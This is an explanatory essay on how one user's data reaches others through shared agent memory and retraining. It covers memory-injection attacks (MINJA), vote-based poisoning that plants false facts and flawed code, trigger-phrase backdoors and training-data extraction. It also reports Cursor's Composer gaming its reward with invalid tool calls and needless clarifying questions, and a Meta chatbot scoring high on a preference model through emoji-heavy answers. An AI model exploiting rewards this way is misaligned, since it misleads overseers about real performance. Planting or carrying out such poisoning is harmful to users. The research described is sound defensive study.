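| The same sentence, naming the current user by mistake | 13 | 19 |

Across all the models and tasks, adding the owner's name to otherwise identical sentences cut misuse from 92 of 305 runs to 1. The last row shows how much depends on the name being right. So and colleagues therefore recommend taking the name from the authenticated session, when the system knows which user it is serving. Working out the owner later is unreliable. A language model given a list of users identified the owner of 69% of unnamed notes, but of none where the username was a phone number.

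### Access rules, cleaning and deletion

A label naming a note's owner works only if the agent respects it, whereas an access rule can keep the agent from seeing the note at all. When So and colleagues tried 54 ways of writing to and searching their shared store, every one exposed some logins to the wrong users. Only dividing the store by user prevented this, and for passwords that amounts to going back to a separate memory for each user.

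Lum and Zhang (2026), in *Kernel-Managed Shared Memory for System-Wide Personalization*, put the access rule in software between the agents and the memory store. An agent can read an item only if it wrote the item or if the item is marked as shared, and anything without a valid mark counts as private. In 450 trials with private items, none reached the wrong agent. All the agents in a trial served the same person, so the trials test whether the rule is enforced more than how it works between strangers. The rule also depends on correctly identifying who is asking. During development, the researchers found that using an agent's own identifier in place of the user's mixed up different users' memories.

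Access rules don't prevent contamination, because the later user is allowed to read the misleading note. Yang and colleagues tried cleaning notes before storing them. A language model rewrote each interaction to remove personal conventions, or stored nothing if it could not separate them from the useful part. Contamination in Slack fell from 57% to 6%, but on the medical databases it fell only from 71% to 33% and from 60% to 41%. The medical agent also stored the code it had written, and the cleaning did not change that code. If Ana had asked for values rounded to whole numbers, the cleaner would delete her request but keep a program that still rounds. If Ben's agent then reused that program to chart interest rates, his chart would show 4% instead of 4.37%.

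The timing of the cleaning matters too. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, simulated online discussions in which one agent was hostile. Summaries of these discussions passed a standard toxicity filter but still made later agents more hostile than summaries of calm discussions did. Cleaning the messages before summarizing them greatly reduced this effect, while cleaning the finished summary could leave it in place.

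A system can also admit only lessons from successful work. When Hu and colleagues raised the required success rate on web tasks from 50% to nearly 100%, the number of attempts that contributed to memory fell from 192 to 34, and the shared pool covered 15 websites instead of 58. Performance was best at a threshold in between. GitHub instead checks records when an agent reads them. It planted false records that cited irrelevant or nonexistent code, and reports that agents consistently caught and corrected them. This works because an agent can compare a claim about code with the code itself, whereas it has no file in which to check what the next user means by "last year".

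People may also plant bad notes on purpose. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called MINJA, in which someone who can only send ordinary requests gets an agent to save malicious records. The survey recommends checking who is authorized to write to a memory. GitHub does this by accepting facts only from work by people who can already change the code. Such a check would be difficult in a memory open to every ChatGPT user, because helpful users and attackers like those who targeted Tay would have the same kind of account.

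If a bad note gets into a shared memory, someone can delete it, which is far easier than removing a lesson from a model's weights. Repository owners can delete single facts from Copilot's memory, and GitHub removes facts that go unused for 28 days. Anthropic logs which agent and session each memory came from, and lets customers restore an earlier version of a memory store.

Deletion gets harder once a system has built new notes from old ones. Lin and colleagues describe a study in which agents developed new skills from earlier ones, some of which were harmful. Removing the harmful originals recovered little of the lost performance. Also removing everything derived from them recovered more, but not all of it. Merging notes improves results but makes deletion harder still. In one of Hu and colleagues' coding tests, a version that only added notes finished with 493 shared entries, while ShareMem,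 which revises and combines notes, finished with one and scored higher. If Ana asked the operator to remove her contribution from that single entry, it is hard to see how they could do so without losing everyone else's.

Anthropic's process for reorganizing memory has a safeguard against bad merges. *Dreams* explains that the process reads an existing store and past sessions and produces a new store, leaving the old one unchanged so that people can inspect the result and discard it. According to *New in Claude Managed Agents*, customers can review the changes first or let the process update the memory automatically. Reviewing the changes adds a release gate to a shared memory, while automatic updates let the system learn from a whole team without anyone approving what it learned.

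## How much of what one user says reaches others through retraining?

When users share a live store, Ben's assistant can read the exact sentence that Ana's assistant saved. Retraining instead uses each conversation in the training set to change the model's weights slightly, so there is no saved sentence to read. What remains of a conversation depends mostly on what it contained and how often similar material appeared.

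Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, asks what it means for a company to use his data to improve its models. If a secret key to one of his accounts gets into a session with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, could a model later give that key to someone who asks for one? If he discusses company plans with ChatGPT, could a competitor learn them? If ChatGPT helps him solve part of a famous mathematical problem, could a later model help somebody else finish it first?

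A key is useful to a stranger only if the model reproduces it exactly, but company plans can come out as facts in any wording. A partial solution might pass on as a specific idea, or it might make the model slightly better at that kind of mathematics, which nobody would connect with Willison. Ana's conversation contains material of each kind. A successor model might learn the general skill of checking for a renamed function whenever a call fails, learn the fact that draw_line is now plot_line, or reproduce her error message verbatim, including her folder name.

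### General skill

The clearest evidence that skill passes on through retraining is the experiment described earlier, in which Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 conversations and raised its AlpacaEval score by 2.6 points, an average of about 0.0002 points per conversation. Some conversations surely contributed more than others, but the average shows why removing Ana's conversation would make no detectable difference on any benchmark.

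Other researchers have had less success with similar data. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection from a website where people compare models. In the WildChat conversations they labeled by hand, 85 of the 86 user messages from the fifth turn onwards contained feedback, most of it negative. They then took exchanges in which the user was dissatisfied and had a stronger model write a new answer that took the complaint into account. These answers made better training material as measured by MT-Bench, a set of short questions written by people, but not by WildBench, whose questions are longer and more complex.

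Liu and colleagues also found that a simpler method, which trains a model toward answers that users praised and away from those they criticized, can make the model worse. One reason is that many of the prompts that led to praise in the LMSYS data were attempts to get the model to break its own rules, and users praised it for complying. A developer who trained on that praise would teach the model to break its rules for everyone, though only a few users wanted that.

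In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) reply that feedback is more useful than such results suggest, and that AI judges fail to detect the improvement. They asked two models to revise answers from 1,000 real exchanges, with and without the user's feedback. The larger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the feedback and 70% without it, and the smaller model in 53% and 26%. When only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, an AI judge preferred that revision in 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller.

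This is a good reason to be cautious about scores from AI judges, but it doesn't settle the disagreement, because Don-Yehiya and colleagues revised single answers and did not train a model on them. Their automatic check for whether a problem had been fixed also agreed only weakly with human annotators on the real conversations, though it agreed well on a separate set of artificial errors.

In a side result that bears more directly on pooling, they used a model to classify whether each piece of real feedback should apply to all future users who ask the same question. It classified 47.9% as applying to all of them, and a human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of its classifications. Ana's correction would qualify, but a request to make a pasta recipe vegan would not. By this estimate, about half of the complaints and corrections people type contain something a developer would want a model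 to apply for everyone.

### Facts and ideas

A model usually can't recall a fact unless the fact appears many times in its training data. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, found that BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, answered about 25% of questions correctly when around ten training documents covered the relevant fact, and more than 55% when around 10,000 did. Adding new facts through fine-tuning is also difficult. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, found that a model learned examples containing new facts more slowly than examples consistent with its existing knowledge.

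If Ana were the only person to mention plot_line, the successor model would therefore probably still offer Ben draw_line. In practice, the library's documentation will mention the new name, and so will hundreds of other programmers whose code has stopped working. Ben may well get plot_line from the next model, but Ana would have contributed very little to that. Something that only Ana knows, such as her employer's plans, is less likely to reach other users, because nobody else is repeating it.

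A user who wants to plant a claim can repeat it themselves. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hilel, Andreas and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker who, like an ordinary user, could write prompts and vote answers up or down but could not edit the answers. They trained Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion weights, on a mix of the attacker's votes and ordinary feedback, using a method that makes upvoted answers more likely and downvoted ones less likely. They then gave the model plain multiple-choice questions, as another user might, and counted how often it gave the planted answer a higher probability than the normal one.

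| What the attacker tried to plant | Attacker's examples | Ordinary examples | Planted answer preferred before the attack | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about imaginary things | 200 | 1,800 | 5% | 51% or 65%, in two versions of the attack |
| False financial headlines | 1,000 | 2,000 | 26.75% | 85% |
| False financial headlines | 1,000 | 10,000 | 32% | 73% |
| Code with a security flaw | 2,000 | 3,000 | 0–3% | 53% |

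The starting figures for the headlines are high because a small model often gets such questions wrong anyway. Each headline result combines 240 training runs, 60 for each of four false stories, so chance is unlikely to explain the change. Scores on a short test of general knowledge barely moved, so a developer who looked only at that test would have missed the change.

A later version of *LLM Hypnosis*, for the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, reports that the effect also appears with a second training method. The attack looks much weaker in a poster on this version, by Hilel, Bhagwat and colleagues. When the model had to answer in its own words, it gave the planted claim about an imaginary thing 11% of the time, compared with 65% on multiple choice. For the false headlines, the figures were 8% and 86.7%. Ben is more likely to ask an open question than to offer the assistant two options,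 so the lower figures better indicate what he would see.

The model in the original experiments was small by current standards, and the attacker supplied a large part of its training data. Even in the runs with 10,000 ordinary examples, the 1,000 planted ones made up 9% of the total. A company with ten million votes would need about a million false ones to reach that share. Hilel and colleagues also drew the ordinary examples from a dataset that Zephyr had already trained on, so those examples could do little to counteract the planted ones. A company may also filter its feedback in ways outsiders can't see.

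For a large service, it matters most whether an attacker needs a certain share of the votes or just a certain number. The poster argues that the number is what counts, and the table gives this some support, since five times as much ordinary feedback reduced the success rate only from 85% to 73%. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found something similar in pre-training. About 250 planted documents were enough to make models of 600 million to 13 billion weights produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, even though the larger models had trained on far more ordinary text. But ordinary text never contradicts a made-up trigger phrase, whereas plenty of it will contradict a false story about Apple. At about 50 votes a day, one person could cast 1,000 in three weeks, but nobody has publicly tested whether that would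 change a model trained on millions of other people's votes.

### Verbatim text

Language models can reproduce parts of their training data word for word, which researchers call memorization. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues recovered about 600 such passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Some contained names and contact details, and some came from text that appeared in only one training document. Repetition makes memorization much more likely. In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022), Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel found that a passage that occurred ten times in the training data appeared in models' output about 1,000 times as often as one that occurred once.

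These studies concern pre-training, but user conversations mostly enter later, in fine-tuning. How much of them a fine-tuned model memorizes depends on the training task. *Exploring Memorization in Fine-tuned Language Models* (Zeng et al., 2024) compared several tasks and found much more memorization when models learned to write dialogue or summaries than when they learned to classify text. Memorizing the wording helps a model imitate a conversation more than it helps a model classify text, which requires only a few features of each example.

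How much a model memorizes also depends on the training method. *Measuring Memorization in RLHF for Code Completion* (Pappu, Porter and colleagues, 2024) found that a model was much less likely to memorize examples used for reinforcement learning from human feedback than examples it learned to imitate directly. However, examples it had already memorized through imitation usually stayed memorized after the reinforcement learning stage. So a developer who uses Ana's chat only to train a scoring model exposes her words far less than one who trains the assistant to imitate the chat.

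Developers commonly train an assistant to produce only its own side of a conversation, which protects users' words a little further, except when the assistant repeats them. If Ana pastes in code that contains her folder name and the assistant returns a corrected copy, the name becomes part of an answer that the next model may learn to imitate, unless the masking step removes it.

More recent work suggests that simple tests understate how much fine-tuning data a model retains. In *Extracting Alignment Data in Open Models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) recovered late-stage training data from open models and compared it with the original datasets. They found at least ten times as much when they looked for close matches in meaning instead of in spelling. A close paraphrase of a private story about a divorce could do nearly as much harm as the original, even with the names changed, although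 a secret key has to be reproduced exactly to matter.

Outsiders can run such comparisons only when they have the training data. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) got ChatGPT to reproduce more than 10,000 passages for about $200, and identified them by searching a large collection of public web text. They could not have recognized a stranger's chat this way, because nobody outside OpenAI has the logs. The lack of confirmed cases in which a major assistant reproduced one user's chat for another is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Willison once asked someone at OpenAI his question about keys, and they told him that the company works hard to prevent this but would not describe how.

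The best-known case of private chats reaching strangers, the chatbot Lee Luda, worked differently. The South Korean company Scatter Lab released Lee Luda, which had the character of a 20-year-old student, in December 2020, and it attracted more than 750,000 users in about three weeks. Scatter Lab withdrew it in January 2021, after it made abusive remarks about minorities and users noticed what looked like real people's names and addresses in its replies. The company had collected the underlying messages through another product, an app that analyzed people's chats with their partners for signs of affection.

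South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission fined Scatter Lab, the company behind the chatbot Lee Luda, 103.3 million won (then about $93,000) in April 2021. The commission found that the company had trained Lee Luda on about 9.4 billion messages from some 600,000 people without removing names, phone numbers or addresses. It also found that the chatbot picked its replies from a database the company had built of about 100 million sentences written by women in their twenties. Lee Luda could therefore repeat a private sentence without having memorized it.

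Lee Luda is better evidence about the frozen shared stores discussed earlier than about training on chats, though it is often cited as a warning about such training. If Scatter Lab had only trained a model on the messages, the chatbot would probably have repeated far fewer of them in full. When the company brought Lee Luda back in 2022, it used a model that composes new sentences.

### The Navier–Stokes dispute

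In September 2026, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had reason to ask Willison's third question about their own work. They had spent about a year working privately together on problems closely related to a $1 million Millennium Prize Problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The prize problem is to determine whether a flow that starts smoothly can develop a singularity, where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. The two used Claude and Codex, and put all their drafts into Codex. On August 15 they obtained a singularity for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

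OpenAI gives its side in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). It had been training a new internal model since August 28. On September 1, its staff heard a rumor that someone had solved two Millennium problems and set the model to work on all the open ones. They later realized the rumor concerned Alpöge and Buckmaster. On September 5, about 88 hours after the first agents started, around 10,000 agents working together proved that a Navier–Stokes flow under a smooth force can develop a singularity.

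Buckmaster learned of this from OpenAI before either side had published. He asked whether the model had been trained on the pair's Codex sessions or had access to them. According to his statement, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, but gave no answer when he asked again about training. He said he did not know whether OpenAI had used the pair's data and was not accusing anyone. The two had thought their prompts were private, according to Scientific American.

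In its first public answer, on September 8, OpenAI wrote that its researchers and agents had seen none of the pair's work before its release, and that nobody had accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It considered it unlikely that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, but said it could not rule this out. But on September 9 it told the New York Times, according to Smithsonian Magazine, that Buckmaster's Codex prompts "over the last two months" could not have influenced the system in any way, including through training.

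The later statement covers the most important period, the two months before September 9, which include the August 15 breakthrough and the weeks of checking that followed. It leaves out most of the year-long project, when the pair worked through the literature and improved earlier results. As worded, it also covers only Buckmaster's prompts and only Codex. OpenAI does not explain these limits in the statement and may have meant nothing more by them. The two-month limit would fit a delay of at least that long between collecting conversations and training on them, but that is a guess.

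It is also unclear whether the sessions were even eligible for training, because the default depends on the type of account. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career*, nobody had established what kind of agreement covered Buckmaster's use of Codex.

Suspicion rested largely on timing and on the resemblance between the proofs. After reading OpenAI's announcement, Buckmaster wrote that the company was admitting to using training data from after the pair's discovery. The date OpenAI gave doesn't establish that, because a model whose training begins on August 28 can learn entirely from material the company collected months before.

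People who had looked at the proofs disagreed about how similar they were. OpenAI said that they differed significantly, and that its own Euler result concerned a fluid with no outside force, so the two sides had proved different statements. But *The Navier-Stokes Week* (2026), eChai Ventures' compilation of public posts and press reports, records that Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics team, granted that the Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's, though he denied any influence. According to the same compilation, Alpöge thought on first reading that the proof looked more like an unpublished Euler proof that he and Buckmaster also had.

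The two sides could have arrived at similar methods without shared data, because both had read the same earlier work. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that both relied heavily on a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed and published over several years. Their technique combines infinitely many well-behaved solutions into one with a singularity, and the remaining step was to make the outside force smooth. The official statement of the prize problem has four versions, two of which allow a smooth force, and OpenAI assigned separate groups of agents to prove or disprove each possibility. The agents could read a stored copy of the internet, so they could have found the method without anyone's private drafts.

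But that public route doesn't rule out a contribution from training either. A model that had become better at this kind of argument by learning from mathematicians' sessions would also start from the published work, but would get further with it. If a model learns an idea as a general skill, nothing distinctive of that idea appears in the final proof. The pair's work certainly influenced OpenAI in one way, because a rumor about it prompted the effort. Neither a per-user memory rule nor an opt-out would have stopped that.

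The two statements also show that it is much easier to establish that data was absent than to measure its effect. OpenAI can say "impossible" without knowing how the model found its proof, as long as its records show that no Codex session from a given period entered the training set. But if some sessions may have gone in after OpenAI separated them from their accounts, it can say only that an effect is unlikely.

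The dispute is poor evidence either way about whether one user's ideas reach others through retraining. Nobody has shown that the sessions were in the training data, but the denial does not cover the whole project, and outsiders have only OpenAI's statements to rely on.

### Finding and removing one person's influence

To measure what a model learned from Ana, a researcher would compare two models:

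influence of Ana = result after training on everyone's data − result after training on everyone's data except hers

The result could be the probability that the model writes plot_line for Ben. Using this definition means training the successor model at least twice. Training also involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, so two runs on identical data give slightly different models. A researcher would need many runs of each kind to tell a small influence from this noise. In the Navier–Stokes case, the researcher would also have had to repeat the search for a proof after each run. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* reports that OpenAI put the cost of the original search in the millions of dollars.

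Influence functions give an estimate with less computation. They use calculus to approximate how a model's answer would change if one training example counted slightly more or less. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied them to models with up to 52 billion weights and found that a typical answer drew on many training passages rather than a single source. A method like this could help a developer roughly rank likely sources, but it needs access to the weights and the training data, and a user such as Buckmaster has neither.

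Removal is hard for a related reason. Training proceeds in steps, and a simplified version of each step is:

new θ = old θ − η × g(old θ, batch of examples)

Here g is the direction in weight space that would increase the model's error on the batch, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Suppose Ana's conversation is in batch 500, so it slightly changes the weights that step 500 produces. Step 501 starts from those weights, so its adjustment is also slightly different, as is the adjustment at every later step. Subtracting the change from step 500 would leave these later differences in place.

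The system reads a note in M(Ana) afresh each time, so after Ana deletes it, the next answer is what it would have been if the assistant had never saved it. This doesn't hold in the cases already described, such as when the system has since built other notes from the deleted one.

The only sure way to remove Ana's conversation from a trained model is to return to a checkpoint from before its first use and train again without it. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) proposes reducing the computation this takes by dividing the data among several separate models and combining their answers. With 20 models, deleting Ana's data would mean retraining only the model that had seen it, on a twentieth of the data. But each model also learns from only a twentieth of the data, which is a serious drawback for an assistant that depends on learning from all of it.

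Other methods try to change the finished weights so that the model no longer shows the unwanted knowledge, but they can hide it without removing it. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), Zhang and colleagues tested methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities. The treated models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose. When the researchers stored the weights at lower precision, a routine way to make models cheaper to run, the figure rose to 83%.

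All these methods also require someone to know what to remove. Ana can open her memory page and delete the note about plot_line, but she can't see which of her conversations OpenAI selected, let alone what a model learned from them.

### Limiting one person's influence in advance

If a developer cannot find or remove one person's influence afterwards, it can limit that influence during training. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee of this kind. At the level of the user, it compares two training sets, D and D′, that are identical except that one contains all of a person's data and the other contains none of it. A training method A satisfies the guarantee if, for every such pair and every set S of possible resulting models:

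P[A(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × P[A(D′) is in S] + δ

The probabilities come from random noise that the method adds during training. The number ε (epsilon) limits how far one person's data can shift these probabilities, and a smaller ε means a stricter limit. The number δ (delta) allows an extra margin, usually far less than one in a million. The formula holds in both directions, so adding Ana's data can't raise or lower the chance of any outcome by more than ε and δ allow.

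If ε = 1 and we ignore δ, the limit is a factor of e, about 2.72. Let S be the set of models that would write plot_line when Ben asks for a chart, and suppose that training without Ana's data produces such a model 10% of the time. With her data included, the chance is at most 27.2% and at least 3.7%. If the chance without her data were 50%, the upper limit would come from the opposite outcome, draw_line, because 50% × 2.72 is 136%, which rules nothing out. The chance of draw_line cannot fall below 50% ÷ 2.72, or 18.4%, so the chance of plot_line cannot exceed 81.6%.

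These are worst cases, and one ordinary user's actual effect would normally be far smaller. But the limit loosens quickly as ε grows. At ε = 10 the factor is about 22,000, so the limit would allow a 10% chance to become almost any probability.

The guarantee can be much weaker for a user if it covers each conversation separately rather than all of them together. If ε = 1 for each conversation and Ana has 200 in the training set, the guarantee for Ana weakens to ε = 200, which is no practical limit. Likewise, if ε = 1 for each vote, the guarantee weakens to ε = 1,000 for an attacker who casts 1,000 votes from one account. A user-level guarantee treats all those votes as one person's contribution, so it helps against the attack in *LLM Hypnosis*, unless the attacker opens many accounts.

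The same arithmetic allows a model to learn what many users teach it. For a group of k users, ε becomes k times as large, so with ε = 1, the data of 20 people together can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of up to about 485 million. If thousands of programmers correct draw_line, the model can learn the new name even under a strict guarantee. Differential privacy can therefore keep almost everything peculiar to Ana out of a successor model while the developer still pools what its users have in common.

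Developers usually achieve the guarantee by capping how much each user's data can change the weights in a training step, then adding enough noise to hide any one user's contribution. The noise makes the model less accurate, but this effect shrinks as more people contribute. Google has used this approach for the models that suggest the next word in Gboard, its phone keyboard. These models are tiny compared with a chatbot, and they learn from what people type on millions of phones. Google reported in 2024 that it had released more than 30 of them, with ε between 0.994 and 13.69 and δ of one in ten billion, counting each device as one user. The lowest ε gives almost exactly the limit in the example with Ana, while the highest gives only a very weak formal guarantee.

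Larger models are harder to train with differential privacy. In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a billion-weight model trained from scratch with ε of at most 2. Its guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, not to each person, and Google likened its performance to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. For consumer chats, the makers of the large assistants mainly describe opt-outs, unlinking and masking, none of which limits how much one person can change the next model.

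## How much faster is live shared memory than retraining?

A live shared memory can pass Ana's correction to Ben almost at once. Retraining takes much longer, and a company's release dates don't show how long.

The delay that matters here is the time from Ana's message to the first moment at which it could change an answer Ben receives. The release interval is the time between one version of a model and the next. These can differ a lot, because a company may stop collecting conversations for a new version long before it releases that version. Suppose it releases a model every T days, stops collecting L days before each release, and trains on everything that has come in since the previous cutoff. A message that arrives just before the cutoff can affect other users after L days. One that arrives just after it has to wait for the following version, which takes L + T days. If messages arrive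 evenly over time:

average delay = L + T/2

If L and T are both 60 days, the delay ranges from 60 to 120 days and averages 90. Releasing twice as often would lower the average only to 75 days, because L stays the same.

A live store saves each note as it arrives, so T is effectively zero and L is the time it takes to write the note, which is seconds or minutes unless somebody has to review the note first.

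### Release dates in 2026

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* date GPT-5.4 Thinking to March 5, 2026 and GPT-5.6 Sol to July 9. ScriptByAI dates GPT-5.5 to April 23. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which copies the company's later announcements, shows GPT-6 in use by late October and GPT-6.2 reaching developers on November 17. That makes four new models in the 257 days after GPT-5.4, or about one every nine weeks. The average falls to about seven weeks if we include GPT-6.1 Terra, which OpenAI released in October but did not offer for ordinary chats.

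OpenAI also changes models without renaming them. It released GPT-5.3 Instant on March 3 and updated it 13 days later to reduce teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe…". It made similar updates to GPT-5.2 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant, and in October it made GPT-6 more concise and less flattering for people on its free and cheapest plans. Some of these changes may not involve training. In January, OpenAI changed GPT-5.2 Instant's personality by editing its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation.

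OpenAI says that GPT-5.3 Instant "directly reflects user feedback" on tone and relevance, but it doesn't say how the feedback got into the model or how old it was. The complaints behind the March 16 update could have come from the previous two weeks or from users of earlier models. Release dates give T but not L. The only hint about L is OpenAI's statement about Buckmaster's prompts, which suggests at least two months. A delay of a few months is a reasonable guess for the main models, and a few weeks is possible for updates under the same name.

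### Cursor's five-hour loop

The coding company Cursor far more often retrains Composer, its model that edits code and runs commands as an agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company does this through reinforcement learning, in which the scores that guide training are called rewards.

Each round starts with billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current checkpoint. Cursor's software converts the users' reactions into rewards, and the training system uses them to adjust all the weights. Cursor then runs the new checkpoint through a set of tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench. If the checkpoint hasn't become significantly worse at anything, Cursor releases it. A round takes about five hours, so users can get several new versions in a day.

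Users usually react within an hour of Composer suggesting an edit. If Ana rejects a call to draw_line on Monday morning, the model that serves Ben that evening may already have learned from her rejection. Cursor wants to update each checkpoint using nearly all data from that same checkpoint, because older data makes the training less reliable. Ana's reaction will therefore probably affect the model within hours or not at all, whereas a company that stores chats for years can use them at any time.

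But one rejection among billions of tokens will change very little. Jackson and colleagues call the training signal noisy and say progress takes large batches. The loop also suits some lessons better than others. In an interview with Sequoia Capital, *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano explains that Composer 2 learned about code libraries in an earlier stage of training, on a huge amount of code. Reinforcement learning then taught it to use its tools and to write code that works. By that account, the name plot_line would mostly reach Composer through the slower stage. The five-hour loop could more easily teach it a habit, such as checking which version of a library is installed before writing code.

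Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, also says that the loop can't build a model from scratch. People have to use a model before it can learn from them, and they won't use a bad one. Cursor therefore does most of the training in advance, partly on simulated tasks, and uses live reactions to improve a model that is already good.

Cursor ran an A/B test, giving different versions to different groups of users. After live training, Composer 1.5's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and the wait for an answer fell by 10.3%. Cursor doesn't give the starting rates or the number of training rounds behind these gains, so readers can't calculate how much a single round contributes.

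Companies can also use the same sessions to train new models, which takes longer. Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI acquired Cursor and released Grok 4.5 in July 2026, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Cursor says the two companies trained the model together on data that included trillions of tokens from Cursor showing how users interact with code and software tools. A programmer's session could therefore affect strangers within hours through Composer and again months later through Grok.

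### The earlier Tab model

Cursor had already used live training on Tab, a smaller model that suggests the next edit while a programmer types. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain the method in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025). In their simplified version, a suggestion earns 0.75 if the user accepts it and −0.25 if the user doesn't, while showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is:

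0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion therefore has a positive expected reward only when p is above 25%, and training discourages suggestions below that threshold. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and collect data for the next step. Tab would handle roughly 25 to 33 million requests in that time.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so nearly all the improvement came from making fewer unwanted suggestions.

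Other developers can copy the method. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an open-source version. The team had too few users to supply the rewards, so it used another AI model as a judge. A small coding model's score rose from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10, slightly above that of a model about 20 times its size. The same judge supplied the rewards and the final scores, so the gain may partly reflect what that judge happens to score highly. The team said it was starting to test the system in a real product.

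### Two faults in Composer's rewards

Composer's live training also taught it two habits that Cursor did not want. One was making invalid tool calls on hard tasks. Composer often has to call a tool, for instance to read a file, and Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid call. On a task that Composer was likely to fail, a proper attempt would probably earn a negative reward, while an invalid call earned nothing. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

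The other habit was harder to spot because it resembled good behavior. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could avoid losing points by asking the user a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit. Sometimes the user needs such a question, but the reward gave Composer no incentive to return to editing. Jackson and colleagues write that the rate of edits falls steeply if nobody intervenes. Cursor noticed the change through its monitoring and adjusted the reward.

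These faults spread across users, which a per-user memory rule is meant to prevent. Ben could get an unnecessary question because of how thousands of other people had reacted to Composer's edits. Jackson and colleagues don't report how long either habit lasted, so it's hard to judge how much damage the loop did before anyone stepped in.

### Meta's five-week cycle

Meta updated its chatbots every few weeks, compared with hours for Cursor and months for OpenAI. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that plays characters created by users of Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta released eight new versions between August 2024 and April 2025, about one every five weeks. For each version, it selected conversations from recent traffic, had people rate or rewrite some of the answers, trained the model and then ran a seven-day A/B test.

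Meta typically tests the new version on 10% of users, so a conversation can affect strangers before Meta decides whether to keep what the model learned. If the conversation goes into the next version, it can affect them within about five weeks.

Seven of the eight versions increased both how often and how much people used the chatbots. The exception, version 12, left the first measure almost unchanged and lowered the second by 2.9%. It had come to score very well on one of the models that Meta uses to predict people's preferences. That model, trained on user traffic, predicted that people would prefer version 12's answers 70.7% of the time, while one trained on internal conversations predicted only 43.7%. Meta then began treating a score above 65% as a warning. Version 12 also used far more emojis. Meta changed its instructions to raters and its mix of data, and the next three versions used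 fewer emojis.

Meta has a commercial reason to shorten this cycle, because fresh data worked better. Nie and colleagues trained two copies of the same starting model, one on prompts from the latest version's users and the other on prompts from earlier versions' users. The fresh prompts raised the amount of use by 10.6% more. Their predictors of human choices also became less accurate quickly. One trained on ratings up to September 23, 2024 matched 72.5% of the choices in that batch, but only 57.2% in a batch from October 18, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

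Longer tasks, however, slow retraining. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background for hours before a user returns to judge the result, and retraining can't use that judgment until the user gives it. Cassano says Cursor is trying to shorten its training rounds for now but will have to lengthen them again as tasks get longer.

### A fault that takes a week to notice

A year has 8,760 hours, so a five-hour loop allows at most 1,752 rounds. A company that releases a model every two months gets six rounds a year. The table shows how many further updates could build on a faulty one if staff took a week to notice the fault. For the shared store, it assumes that each task takes ten minutes and can read a note from the task before it.

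| System | First possible effect on another user | Most updates in a year | Updates that could build on the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model every two months | Probably months | 6 | 0 |
| Meta's chatbots, about every five weeks | Weeks | About 10 | 0 |
| Composer, every five hours | Hours | About 1,750 | 33 |
| Tab, every two hours | Hours | About 4,400 | 84 |
| Live shared store, ten-minute tasks | Minutes | About 52,600 in sequence | About 1,000 in sequence |

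A shared store that gets Ana's note to Ben in ten minutes is about 30 times as fast as Composer's loop and about 13,000 times as fast as the 90-day average in the earlier example. By this measure, Composer is much closer to a live store than to an ordinary model release, even though it learns by changing its weights.

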